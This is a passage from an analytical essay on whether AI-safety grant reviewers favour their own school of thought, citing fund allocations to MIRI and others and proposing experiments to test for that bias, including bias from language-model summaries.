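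| Recipient | Main Track | Freedom Track | Fairness Track |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network (two projects) | $43,000 | $161,000 | $0 |
| SecureDNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 |
| Responsible AI lab at Cornell University | $0 | $0 | $170,000 |

MIRI might have done much worse in a round without the Freedom Track. But these figures are not a clean comparison between schools. The Freedom and Fairness tracks existed to promote particular goals, and SecureDNA is not an alignment project. Soares, MIRI's president, sat on the Main Track, so a conflict of interest may have kept that track's figure for MIRI low. Recommenders also have less reason to give money to an applicant that someone else is already funding, so a zero doesn't always mean a low opinion.

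A better test would divide the recommenders at random into two groups and give each group the same applications and budget. If the groups split the money between schools in nearly the same way, the choice of recommenders would matter less than this prediction implies. Past rounds could provide a rougher test, since the fund publishes its recommendations and changes its recommenders, but a researcher would have to adjust for which schools applied each year.

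If reviewers favour work from their own school of thought, adding reviewers without changing the mix of schools should not help a small school. A funder with 20 scores for each proposal could test this without recruiting anyone. It could repeatedly pick five of the 20 reviewers, in the same mix, and compare the winners with those chosen by all 20. If the small school's proposals did better with all 20 than with five, that would count against the prediction.

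Finally, reviewers from rival schools should disagree more about whether a project matters than about whether its authors can carry it out. In 2016 MIRI accepted many of the technical criticisms but not the low opinion of its agenda. Funders could test this prediction by scoring technical quality and relevance separately and comparing how far the schools differ on each. If they differed just as much on technical quality, either the schools would disagree about methods too, or their reviewers would be marking down methods because they disliked the conclusions, as Mahoney's referees did.

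Personal ties would complicate all of these tests. In 2025 the round that had Soares as a recommender gave MIRI $1,607,000. One commenter on *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* expects many recipients to be friends and former colleagues of the people giving the money, because the field is so small. The commenter thinks this is inevitable, and acceptable if everyone recognises it. It would still be a serious problem for a study of cognitive particularism, so the matched proposals would need to have names removed.

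### Shared views may reflect knowledge

Most reviewers may prefer an approach because it is better. If 80% of alignment researchers have looked at agent foundations and chosen something else, a panel that gives it little money may be acting on knowledge rather than prejudice. In that case, a panel with equal numbers from each school would give the weaker school too much weight, as would a medical panel split evenly between doctors and homeopaths.

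A majority's opinion is stronger evidence when its members reached it independently. Suppose a researcher who chooses independently picks the better of two approaches 60% of the time. If 80 of 100 such researchers pick A, the odds that A is better are tens of billions to one. If only ten people chose independently, eight of them picking A, and everyone else adopted a mentor's view, the field could still split 80 to 20, but the odds would be only about 11 to 1.

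Alignment mentors choose trainees who share their interests, and funders pay the salaries of the people who later become reviewers. The size of a school of thought therefore depends partly on earlier funding decisions, and a funder that treats size as evidence of quality may be relying on its own past opinions.

It is also hard to find reviewers who know an area well but don't belong to one of its schools. The post on the fund's closure argues that full-time grantmakers rarely have "deep" models of an area, which makes it hard for them to back promising ideas that others overlook. The fund therefore relied mainly on people who spent most of their time on the kind of work it funded. Such people know more, but they have usually committed their careers to one approach. A full-time grantmaker may have less stake in any school but still end up following the most popular one.

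The best way to distinguish knowledge from particularism would be to have reviewers make predictions and later check them. For each project, reviewers could predict whether it will produce a specific result within two years and whether researchers from other schools will use it. If reviewers from the largest school predict the outcomes of rival projects as accurately as those of their own, their low scores for rivals deserve more trust. If they are systematically too pessimistic about rivals, funders should give those scores less weight. This would not settle whether a line of research will eventually make AI safe, which is what the schools disagree about, because a project can meet all its milestones and still turn out not to matter.

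### Reviewers may know their camps

Alignment reviewers may also be better than most at noticing particularism. The field is small enough that many of them know which school a colleague belongs to, as the members of the British physics committees did. Habryka's platform lets donors read evaluations and watch evaluators argue before deciding whom to follow. A donor who knows that an evaluator favours theorems can give less weight to that evaluator's praise for a theorem than to their praise for an experiment.

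Habryka also gives nobody a veto, so a school that most evaluators dislike can still get money if one donor trusts one evaluator who likes it. This should protect small schools better than an average does. It could also protect bad projects, since a donor might trust an evaluator with poor judgement.

But donors then need to be impartial when they choose evaluators. A donor who believes in experiments may sincerely conclude that evaluators from that school have the best judgement, and give them most of the budget. Even if every evaluator scored honestly, the donor would be showing cognitive particularism. In 2025 the three Freedom Track recommenders directed $13.99 million, although the fund had expected $2–4 million, while the three Fairness Track recommenders directed $1.8 million. Tallinn may have had excellent reasons for this, but it shows how much can depend on one donor's opinion of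 the reviewers.

Reviewers who are aware of their bias can also overcorrect. Lamont's panelists said people were tough on their own field, perhaps partly to look fair. An alignment reviewer who worries about seeming partisan might lower an ally's score by more than favouritism would have raised it. The matched-pairs experiment would detect this too, since reviewers would score proposals from their own school lower.

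### Language models as reviewers

Language models already help some of these reviewers. An organiser commented on *Lightcone Commons* that the Survival and Flourishing Fund used AI in roughly five to ten ways in 2026, including to suggest improvements to recommenders' notes. The funders' accounts don't establish whether a model would give higher scores to proposals that sound like its own writing, but it is plausible, because a model may treat familiar phrasing as a sign of clarity. A funder could test this by having a model rewrite a random half of the proposals without changing their content, then comparing the scores that this model, a different model and human reviewers give to both halves. A preference for style would not in itself be cognitive particularism, but it would disadvantage a school whose members write differently or avoid using AI. Summaries may be the more immediate concern,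 because a model trained on little agent foundations research might leave out the point that makes a proposal interesting to its own school. If all twelve recommenders read summaries from that model, they would all miss the point.
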